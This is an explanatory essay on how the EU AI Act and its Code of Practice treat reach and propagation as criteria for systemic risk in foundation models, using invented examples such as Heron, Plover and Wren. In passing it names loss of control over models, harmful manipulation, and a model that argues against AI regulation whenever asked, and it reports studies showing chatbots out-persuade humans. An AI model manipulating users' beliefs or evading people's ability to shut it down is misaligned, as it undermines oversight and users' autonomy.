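# Reach and propagation as criteria for systemic risk in the regulation of foundation models

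## Foundation models, the firms that build on them, and the law that covers them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One model may write code for a bank, answer an airline's customers and summarise a doctor's notes. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on the developers of all such models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act ties that risk partly to reach, which is how widely people use a model, and to propagation, which is the spread of a fault or its effects from a model to the products built on it and the people they affect.

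Reach and propagation both depend on what happens to a model after it leaves its developer. The sequence of firms leading from the developer to the people the model affects is called the value chain, or supply chain. An example is the easiest way to learn the Act's terms for these firms.

### From the developer to the job applicant

Suppose a company called Aldermoor trains a model called Heron. Heron is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, with some code to run it. The European Commission explains in its answers to questions from businesses that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. When Aldermoor puts Heron behind a chat window, the chatbot is the AI system and Heron is the model inside it. Separate sets of rules cover models and systems.

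Aldermoor is the model provider, meaning the firm that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the firm charges money and, under the scope article reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), wherever the firm is located. A free release can count as placing a model on the market. So can purely internal use, if the model is essential to a service that the firm offers others in the EU or if it affects the rights of people there.

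Aldermoor licenses Heron to Cumulon, a cloud company that resells models from many developers through a single catalogue and bill. Cumulon did not develop Heron and does not sell it under its own name, so it is not the model provider, and the Act has no obvious category for it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act rests on a chain of three layers (model provider, system provider, deployer) and barely covers the cloud and model platforms in between, which could be pivotal for monitoring risks and passing on information. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the project, but the argument hardly favours them, since it could lead to new duties for such companies.

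Siftwell, a software firm, rents Heron from Cumulon and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. That makes Siftwell a downstream provider, a firm that builds an AI system on a model, usually one made by someone else. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a "high-risk" use, so Siftwell's tool falls under the rules for high-risk systems whichever model it uses.

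Now suppose Siftwell trains Heron further, on 100,000 old CVs. It has changed the model itself, which makes it a downstream modifier as well. Does it also become the provider of a new model? Almost certainly not. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. Some arithmetic shows how high that bar is:

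- Say Heron has 200 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. A third of that is 10^25.
- As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. At 1,000 tokens per CV, Siftwell's extra training comes to 6 × 200 billion × 100 million, or 1.2 × 10^20 operations.
- Siftwell falls short of the bar by a factor of more than 80,000.

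If Heron is a systemic-risk model and Siftwell cannot determine or estimate its training computation, a fixed threshold of one third of 10^25 floating-point operations applies instead. Siftwell's modification used less than 1/27,000 of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, and expects more to do so as firms use more computation to modify models. For now, a model can have a great many altered versions, some of which may behave quite differently, without any new firm taking on a model provider's duties.

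A logistics company in Ghent buys Siftwell's tool to fill warehouse jobs. The company is the deployer, an organisation or person that uses an AI system in its own work. (If it had only bought licences for its staff to use a model already on the market, it would not have had to check the model's compliance, and the Commission gives almost exactly this example.) Ines applies for one of the jobs. The tool ranks her 212th out of 240, and no recruiter opens her file.

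Ines has no account with Aldermoor and has probably never heard of Heron. But if Heron tends to misread foreign qualifications, this harms her, and may also harm applicants to every other employer whose tool contains the same model. Real chains are more complicated than hers. Meyers and colleagues point out that many products combine several models and developers use the outputs of some models to build others.

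### Four ways a model reaches its users, and who can observe them

Heron reached the employer through a cloud company. It could have reached the employer in other ways, and different parties would hold the records of its use in each case.

People who use the developer's own app sign up with Aldermoor and type into its chatbot. Aldermoor can count accounts, log conversations and estimate which country each user is in. Nobody has better information about these users, but Aldermoor still cannot count them exactly, because one person may hold two accounts and a family may share one.

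An API lets other software send requests to a model. If Siftwell had bought API access from Aldermoor directly, Aldermoor would see Siftwell's account and the number and length of its requests. It would also see their text unless the contract ruled that out. It would not know whether 10,000 requests came from one busy recruiter or a thousand occasional ones. Siftwell knows which employers it serves, but only those employers know what happened to the applicants.

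If Siftwell gets the model through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company is between it and Aldermoor. Arrangements vary, but the cloud company typically runs the model on its own machines and receives the requests there. Aldermoor learns only what its contract entitles it to, which may be little more than the volume it needs for billing, and it may never learn that Siftwell exists.

Aldermoor might also publish Heron's weights for anyone to download, which would make Heron an open-weight model. The site that hosts the file can count downloads, but download counts are a poor measure of use. One copy may serve a whole ministry while another goes unused on a student's laptop, and automated software may download the same file every night. Once someone runs a copy on their own hardware, only they can observe how it is used.

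A popular model is often distributed through several of these routes at once, so no single firm has a full record of its use. This is awkward for a law that takes reach into account, because the firm with the legal duties can hand over only the data it has.

### "Systemic risk" before AI law borrowed it

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the chance that one failure spreads through the connections between institutions until the whole system stops working properly. Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, its lenders lose money. A bank in trouble sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the price of the same assets held elsewhere. Depositors who see one bank fail may also withdraw their money from others that look similar. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, an American money-market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785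 million of its debt. The fund's shares fell below the one dollar that investors had come to treat as certain, investors rushed to withdraw from other funds too, and companies with no link to Lehman found it hard to renew their short-term loans. Regulators later imposed stricter requirements on the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others, which they identified partly by scoring size and interconnection.

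The AI Act keeps the idea of spreading harm by including possible spread across the value chain in its definition of systemic risk, but the analogy with banking is loose. Banks pass losses to one another, and each loss makes another failure more likely. Heron can pass a fault to Siftwell's tool, but the failure of that tool does not normally weaken the other tools built on Heron. If the tools fail together, it is because they are all built on Heron.

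The Act also uses "systemic risk" more broadly than finance does. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of these models must address: cyberattacks, loss of human control over the AI, harm to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. One person with a sufficiently capable model might cause some of these without involving a chain of firms or a large public. Reach and propagation are therefore much better criteria for some of the risks the law calls systemic than for others.

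### Two levels of duty for model providers

The lower level applies to every general-purpose AI model. The Commission's rough test for what counts as one is training with more than 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. That is about the computation it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Under Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, the provider must

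- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

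Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative. They must still meet the copyright obligations and publish the summary of training content. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

The upper level applies to models that carry systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a particular model as carrying it. Heron was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies, and Article 55 adds four duties for Aldermoor. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they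 come from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. It must also secure the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Of the duties at this level, incident reporting bears most directly on propagation. The European Commission reads "serious incident" to include a malfunction of the model that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms, including breaches of the laws protecting fundamental rights. If a flaw in Heron caused Siftwell's tool to discriminate unlawfully, Aldermoor could therefore have an incident to report, even though the harm occurred two firms away. It is less clear whether Aldermoor would learn of the incident.

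A provider on the lower level has no comparable duty once its model is on the market. Meyers and colleagues add that the Act does not require such a provider and its downstream firms to share information about serious incidents with each other. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have intended this, to limit the burden and leave responsibility with the firms that know most about each use. Even so, a modest model built into thousands of products could spread a fault widely while its developer has no duty to monitor for it. This is the main practical reason to care whether a model's reach can move it to the upper level.

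Providers on either level can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models.

### When the duties began, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
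| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model providers begin |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, adopts the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for hiring tools and other listed uses |

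The Commission counts every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model, whatever name the provider gives it. As the Commission acknowledges, a release that looks new may therefore still benefit from the transition period for older models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does without unpublished details of the training.

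For the first year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce a risk, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the tool of first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Limited capacity may also constrain enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget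 inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The amendments did not delay the model rules, although most of the publicity concerned delays. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change the definition of systemic risk or Articles 51 to 55, which cover the classification of systemic-risk models and both levels of duty.

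It did change provisions around those rules. The Commission still assesses whether a code of practice is adequate and publishes the result, but it can no longer approve the code through a formal implementing act. Suppliers of AI models for high-risk systems can now be fined if they do not agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The AI Office also has a wider remit. It now has sole charge of most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation, give the "reach" of those services as part of the reason for the platform rule.

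In the invented chain, the AI Office supervises both Heron and Aldermoor's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises Siftwell's hiring tool because Siftwell built it on another company's model. Aldermoor already faces fines if it neglects Heron's systemic risks, but the high-risk rules for the tool that ranked Ines do not apply until December 2027.

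## How EU law decides that a model carries systemic risk

Heron falls on the upper level because its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of how many employers use it. The AI Act does refer to reach in its definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and in the designation criteria in Annex XIII. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and a lawyer can read them to mean either that wide use alone is enough to move a model to the upper level or that it is never enough.

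### The definition, clause by clause

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code, reproduces the definition of systemic risk. The definition first limits systemic risk to risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models (the capability clause). Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

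Taken literally, the capability clause excludes any risk that older and weaker models pose just as much. It would exclude Heron's trouble with foreign qualifications, for example, since a worse model would probably misread them more often. Before the text was final, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political deal, raised the possibility that the known risks of smaller models would fall outside the definition even when they became systemic. "Specific to" may mean something looser, such as "typical of", but no court has ruled on it.

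The clause also ties the definition to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the test recursive because it measures the most advanced models against themselves. On the wording alone, a model whose capabilities counted as high-impact in 2024 may no longer meet the definition in 2026, even if ten times as many people use it by then.

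The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that this covers much more than trade. The EU adopted the Act largely under its power to harmonise the internal market, so wider harms to society that affect the market indirectly may well count too.

That impact may be "due to their reach", where "their" most naturally refers to the models, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, health, safety, public security or society as a whole. Because the definition joins these two causes with "or", a model's reach can be enough to establish a significant impact without anyone identifying a harm. This is odd in a definition of risk, and the drafting history below shows how it came about.

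The definition ends with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", but it is unclear whether they apply only to the negative effects listed just before them or to the risk or its impact. If they apply only to the negative effects, a regulator relying on reach need not show any path by which harm could spread. If they apply to the risk or its impact, the regulator always has to show one. The comma before "that" slightly favours the second reading, which the Code adopts by applying the words to the impact.

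"Can be" is easy to satisfy because it requires only possible spread. "Across the value chain" is harder to satisfy in some of the cases that worry regulators most. For example, someone who designs a pathogen with the help of a developer's own chatbot is only one step away from the developer. This case fits the definition only if that single step counts as the chain, or if the spread of the harm through the population counts as propagation. The Code treats such attacks as systemic, so it must rely on some loose reading of this kind.

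The definition therefore seems to require advanced capabilities in every case, with reach as one way of making the resulting risk significant. But according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which suggests that reach alone could be enough. The same sentence, however, starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the "or" does not settle the question.

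### Two routes to the upper level

Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, provides two ways for a model to enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations. A model below that line can still qualify if tests show that it matches the frontier. (How well computation stands in for capability is a separate dispute.)

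On this route, Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they will often know before the model meets the condition. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the category. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likens this rebuttal to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on "gatekeeper" platforms, and suggests that lawmakers allowed it because they knew so little about risks unique to the most capable models.

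The other route is designation by the Commission, which may decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models on the first route. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue this non-binding alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

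The Commission must take seven criteria into account, which artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out from Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or indications of it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
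- whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption has a much weaker effect than the one based on computation, which classifies a model as carrying systemic risk above 10^25 operations unless the provider can show otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. The provider does not have to report reaching that number, because the duty to notify applies only to high-impact capabilities.

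The annex sets no number for the final criterion, although Carey gives a figure of one million end-users. It is also unclear whether a person who uses the model at work for a registered company counts as an end-user as well as part of a business user. Counting either end-users or business users raises its own problems.

Carey's more important complaint is that the annex gives no weights. A company cannot tell whether the Commission will look for a model that meets most of the criteria or one that is extreme on a single criterion. Suppose two models each have 12,000 business users, but one performs close to the frontier and the other far below it. The annex requires the Commission to consider both facts about each model, but does not specify how many users, if any, would make up for the weaker model's lower capabilities. This is a fair criticism, though a rule with fixed weights would be easier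 to game. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and could use one to set a threshold for the number of end-users.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but not until six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A sharp fall in use might qualify if the Commission had relied heavily on reach. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU courts, where the meaning of Article 3(65) would probably be the main issue.

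### How reach lost its own place in the law

Much of the confusion dates from seven weeks in the autumn of 2023, when Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. In a note of 17 October, the Council's Spanish presidency suggested separate tiers for "very capable" foundation models and for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale" (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Providers in the second tier would have had to submit their systems to regular testing by outside experts and set up a process for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones.

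The obligations would have covered systems used at scale because wide adoption might bring higher risks. A system would count as used at scale once it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, which in such drafts usually means that they are open to negotiation. A provider whose system reached either threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that the system did not pose the risks associated with wide adoption. The obligations might also have extended to a system below the thresholds if it created risks that rules on the underlying model could not deal with.

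The same two numbers appear in the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a platform service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The match can hardly be a coincidence, but the Act requires both numbers and counts active users, whereas the October note would have required only one and counted registered users, who can include people who signed up once and never returned. In the Act, the numbers help to identify companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Having 10,000 business users may be good evidence of that dependence but weak evidence of how dangerous an AI model is.

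Google objected to the whole tier in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which called user numbers a poor and unstable measure of risk. It pointed out that they vary over time, that nobody knows them until after release, and that it is unclear how to count users when one model sits inside many applications. The objection to the counting was sound, although Google had an obvious interest as a company able to put an AI system in front of hundreds of millions of people. The October note itself called the calculation straightforward for systems provided through an API, but conceded that someone still had to develop a method for those distributed as a software library.

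By 28 November the presidency had moved the test from systems to models. Its new draft, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), made reach a separate ground for classification. A model would carry systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities, if it had a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach, or if the AI Office decided that it had equivalent capabilities or impact. The threshold of 10,000 business users now created a presumption of significant impact and carried the same duty to notify as the compute threshold, then 10^26. The draft dropped the threshold of 45 million end users.

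As ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's approach to foundation models. Five days after the meeting, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) no longer treated reach as a separate ground for classification, so fewer models could qualify through popularity. It also lowered the compute threshold tenfold, which let more qualify through computation.

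Deleting the old point (b), on reach, left inconsistencies in the text. The 6 December draft still allowed the AI Office to act against models with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", but the new point (b) was the provision containing those words, so it referred to itself. The final Act corrects the reference to point (a) alone but keeps the word "impact". The Commission therefore has to look for an impact equivalent to something that point (a) describes only in terms of capabilities.

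| Version | Role of reach | Business users | End users | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Tier for AI systems "used at scale" | 10,000 | 45 million | Not yet fixed |
| 28 November 2023 | Separate ground for classifying a model | 10,000 | No number | 10^26 |
| 6 December 2023 | Part of the definition | No number in the articles | No number in the articles | 10^25 |
| Final Act | Part of the definition and a criterion for designation | 10,000 | Criterion without a number | 10^25 |

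After removing reach as an independent ground for classification, lawmakers later made it an independent cause of significant impact in the definition of systemic risk. The 6 December draft required a systemic risk to have a significant impact due to reach *and* to carry actual or foreseeable negative effects. The final definition replaces "and with" with "or due to", so the significant impact can come from either reach or negative effects.

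### Whether reach alone is enough

One argument for requiring advanced capabilities is that the capability clause is in a binding article and has no exception for popular models. Another is that lawmakers deleted the separate ground, which was a reach test, in December 2023. A third is practical, because Article 55 obliges the provider of a designated model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are defined as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a weak but popular model, its provider could reply that the model has no such capabilities and hence no systemic risks to assess, so the designation would be valid but its main duty would have nothing to apply to.

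However, a model with high-impact capabilities already qualifies on the first route. If designation also required those capabilities, the Commission would hardly need the power to designate, except to catch providers that had failed to notify. The words "or an impact" in Article 51 would have no effect, and courts generally avoid such readings. It would also be strange to presume that a model has a high impact once it reaches 10,000 business users if that impact could never affect its classification.

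The drafting history also gives the broader reading some support. The November draft already defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and it also made reach a separate ground for classification. Its drafters evidently either saw no conflict between the two provisions or overlooked one.

Official explanations have tended towards the broader reading. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces questions and answers, apparently the Commission's, which say that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market "for other reasons". Legal commentary sometimes implies the same reading by omission. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, quotes the definition from "a significant impact" onwards and leaves out the capability clause, so reach looks sufficient. Palumbo keeps both elements, attributing the systemic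 character of these models to their capabilities and their reach, so that a model with few customers can qualify. That conclusion is secure, but it leaves open whether a model with many customers and ordinary capabilities can also qualify.

An intermediate reading probably strains the text least. "Equivalent" need not mean "identical", so the Commission could designate a model whose capabilities fall somewhat short of the frontier if its wide use gives it a comparable impact. Reach could then justify designating a strong model but would never be enough on its own. Recital 110 fits this reading, since under it systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A designation based only on 10,000 business users would be far easier to challenge in court.

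Carey would see this argument as a symptom of how the Act handles uncertainty. He argues that the Act makes uncertainty about these models a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it, by using "systemic risk" as a label for what regulators do not yet know. He also objects that a model either carries systemic risk or does not, whereas the rules for AI systems have several levels. On reach, at least, the drafting history suggests a less theoretical explanation, which is that negotiators removed a rule in a hurry and left parts of it in the text.

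### What the Code of Practice makes of the definition

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models already classified as carrying systemic risk, so it does not determine which models qualify. But the drafters had to turn Article 3(65) into something companies could use, and Appendix 1 of the chapter shows how they understood the article's clauses. They divided the characteristics of systemic risk into two groups.

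Three are essential. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Reach is not among them. It appears in the second group, the "contributing characteristics", in the form of a risk that "increases with model reach". The others in this group are

- dependence on capabilities;
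- speed, where harm may outpace attempts to limit it;
- the potential to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- asymmetry, where a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Asymmetry weighs against relying on reach, since one person among a few hundred users can do enormous damage. The Code takes both into account, but neither can replace the capability requirement. This is the narrow reading of the definition, and the Act allows providers to rely on the Code. The Code does not bind the courts, but a provider contesting a designation based on reach would surely cite it.

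The Code also treats user numbers as a possible source of systemic risk. In Zacherl's edition, it includes people who use "an AI system in which the model is integrated", whereas Annex XIII mentions only registered end-users. For Heron, the Code's wording would include the recruiters who use Siftwell's tool, most of whom never registered with Aldermoor, but not Ines, who does not use the tool.

Companies that sign the chapter must consider four specified risks for every model it covers:

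- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, such as making it much easier for someone to develop or use these weapons.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, including large attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

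Manipulation is the only one of the four listed risks with an obvious link to mass use, and even a manipulation campaign could target a handful of officials. A model's tendency to make the same mistake in thousands of products is not on the list. Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and damage to critical sectors. That process could identify such a fault, but whether it does depends largely on the provider's judgement. Carey warned about this while the Code was still in draft, because developers have most of the expertise and he expected them to concentrate on risks they can quantify and model technically.

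### Three models put to the test

Some invented cases show how far the result depends on the choice of reading.

Kestrel took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and has 2,000 users, all of them at drug companies and research institutes. It is over the compute threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission and the upper-level duties apply. The small user base is a weak defence because the provider has to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, and the number of users reflects how the company sells Kestrel. Google noted in its own lobbying paper that a system with few users can have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. If Kestrel can help design a dangerous virus, 2,000 users are enough for it to present a systemic risk.

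Training Plover took 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Its developer offers it through a free chatbot with 60 million registered users in the EU, about one in seven of the population, and sells API access to 400 companies. Plover would have exceeded the October 2023 threshold for end users by 15 million. Under the Act it triggers no presumption, because 400 companies is far below the threshold of 10,000 and the Act sets no threshold for end users.

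Much then depends on how good Plover is. If tests show that it matches the most advanced models, it belongs in the category on capabilities alone, whatever its popularity. If it falls a little short, the Commission could designate it by giving weight to the 60 million. If it is a cheap and mediocre model with a very successful app, only the broadest reading allows designation, and its developer would have good grounds to appeal.

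Wren is a small language model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model on the Commission's rough test, but less than a thirtieth of the compute threshold. Its developer licenses it to one medical software company, which uses it to summarise patient records and flag urgent cases. Hospitals in twelve EU countries have installed the software.

Measured by registered users, Wren has almost no reach. Its developer may have one registered business user and no registered end-users, even if 40,000 doctors and nurses see the model's output every day and several million patients depend on it. Yet if an update made Wren overlook signs of sepsis, the fault could appear in all twelve countries within hours. Wren is the best fit of the three models for the words about propagation across the value chain, and the worst fit for the capability clause.

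The final annex does not count the high-risk applications built on a model, although the presidency considered this as a measure of potential impact in its October 2023 note. Providers would have declared the number when they registered each application. This criterion would have done little to get Wren designated, because one product installed in hundreds of hospitals is still one application. The scientific panel could send the Commission an alert about Wren, but to designate it the Commission would have to argue that a small model's position in health care gives it an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Without designation, patients would have to rely on the rules for medical devices and high-risk AI systems, which apply mainly to the software company.

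### No known designation on reach

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model on the basis of reach, so the broader reading remains untested. A designation should not stay secret for long, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

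However, the AI Office has begun to collect information, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, saw the process from their side. He concludes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed an EU representative where they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The AI Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

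Those additional questions went to companies whose models were already on the upper level. For a model like Plover or Wren, the AI Office would first have to learn how widely people use it, and no one has to report that without being asked. The Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel through which downstream providers can report problems. That channel may be the most useful for judging reach, because a software company that builds on a little-known model is often the only firm that knows which hospitals or employers depend on it.

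## Why wide use counts as a source of risk

Collecting user numbers for models like Plover and Wren makes sense only if wide use makes a model more dangerous. Recital 110 asserts that it does, without giving a reason. Supporters of a reach criterion can make three arguments, each of which needs different evidence: small harms add up, a popular model can change what a whole society believes, and fixing a popular model protects many people at once.

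### Small harms, many users

Suppose a model seriously harms one in 100,000 of its users each year, say through bad advice about medication. With 5,000 users, that comes to 0.05 cases a year, or one every twenty years. With 50 million users, it comes to 500 cases a year, or more than one a day, even though the model itself is no worse.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same as use grows, but it may not. The rate could rise if later users are less careful than early ones, or fall because a developer with 50 million customers can afford more testing and hears about faults sooner. The calculation also assumes that regulators should care about totals, which few people would dispute.

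One objection is that a large number of cases doesn't make a risk systemic. Ladders injure many people every year, but people don't call them a systemic risk. Each user's risk from the popular model is still one in 100,000. If the same 50 million people were divided among 10,000 models with 5,000 users each, and the rate stayed the same, there would still be 500 cases. The total therefore reflects how much people use AI, not anything special about that model.

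This is correct, but regulators still have a good reason to look at popular models first. If a €1 million evaluation halves the rate of harm, it prevents 250 cases in its first year for the model with 50 million users, at €4,000 per case. For the model with 5,000 users, it prevents one fortieth of a case, at €40 million per case. However, this argument is about where to spend money, while the Act's criterion is systemic risk.

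The 500 cases add up to a systemic risk only if something connects them or makes them worse together. One possibility is a shared error. If the cases are independent, the yearly count will rarely differ from 500 by more than about 45, and hospitals and insurers can plan for it. If they all come from one fault that appears once in twenty years, the average is still 500 a year, but there may be nineteen years with no cases and then a public emergency with 10,000.

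Wide use can also push harm past a tipping point. If a chatbot wrongly tells a few customers that their bank is failing, little happens beyond those customers moving their savings, but if it tells enough of them, their withdrawals could make the bank fail. The speed at which harm occurs matters too, because 500 poisonings in a weekend would overwhelm health services that could cope with 500 in a year. When harm is irreversible, a regulator cannot wait for the first cases before ordering a fix, and with a popular model those first cases may number in the thousands.

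All of these are worse in a widely used model, but a large user base does not imply any of them. A regulator who knows that a model has 50 million users still has to find out whether its failures are connected.

### Influence on what people believe

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, make a more specific argument. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and looked for risks that exist only when many people use the same model. In their threat model, a chatbot influences which facts and arguments its users come across, and this gradually changes what each of them knows and believes. Across a large user base, the individual changes add up to an effect on society. They give four examples:

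- political bias, as when a model argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it;
- sociodemographic bias, such as gender stereotypes in the stories a model writes;
- cultural bias, for instance towards American norms, which could make societies more alike and give less-represented groups a worse service;
- misinformation, such as wrong answers about climate change.

None of this requires an advanced model or malicious users. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think these harms are almost certainly happening already. They infer this from how widely people use the models and do not try to measure the harms.

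The threat model partly escapes the objection about dividing up the users. Ten thousand small models with different biases would push people in different directions, and much of the effect would cancel out. One model with 50 million users pushes them all the same way. (The difference shrinks if rival models happen to share the same biases.)

Chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

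*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, describes the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The researchers offered the better human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and time to prepare, but the AI was still more persuasive in every comparison.

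| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
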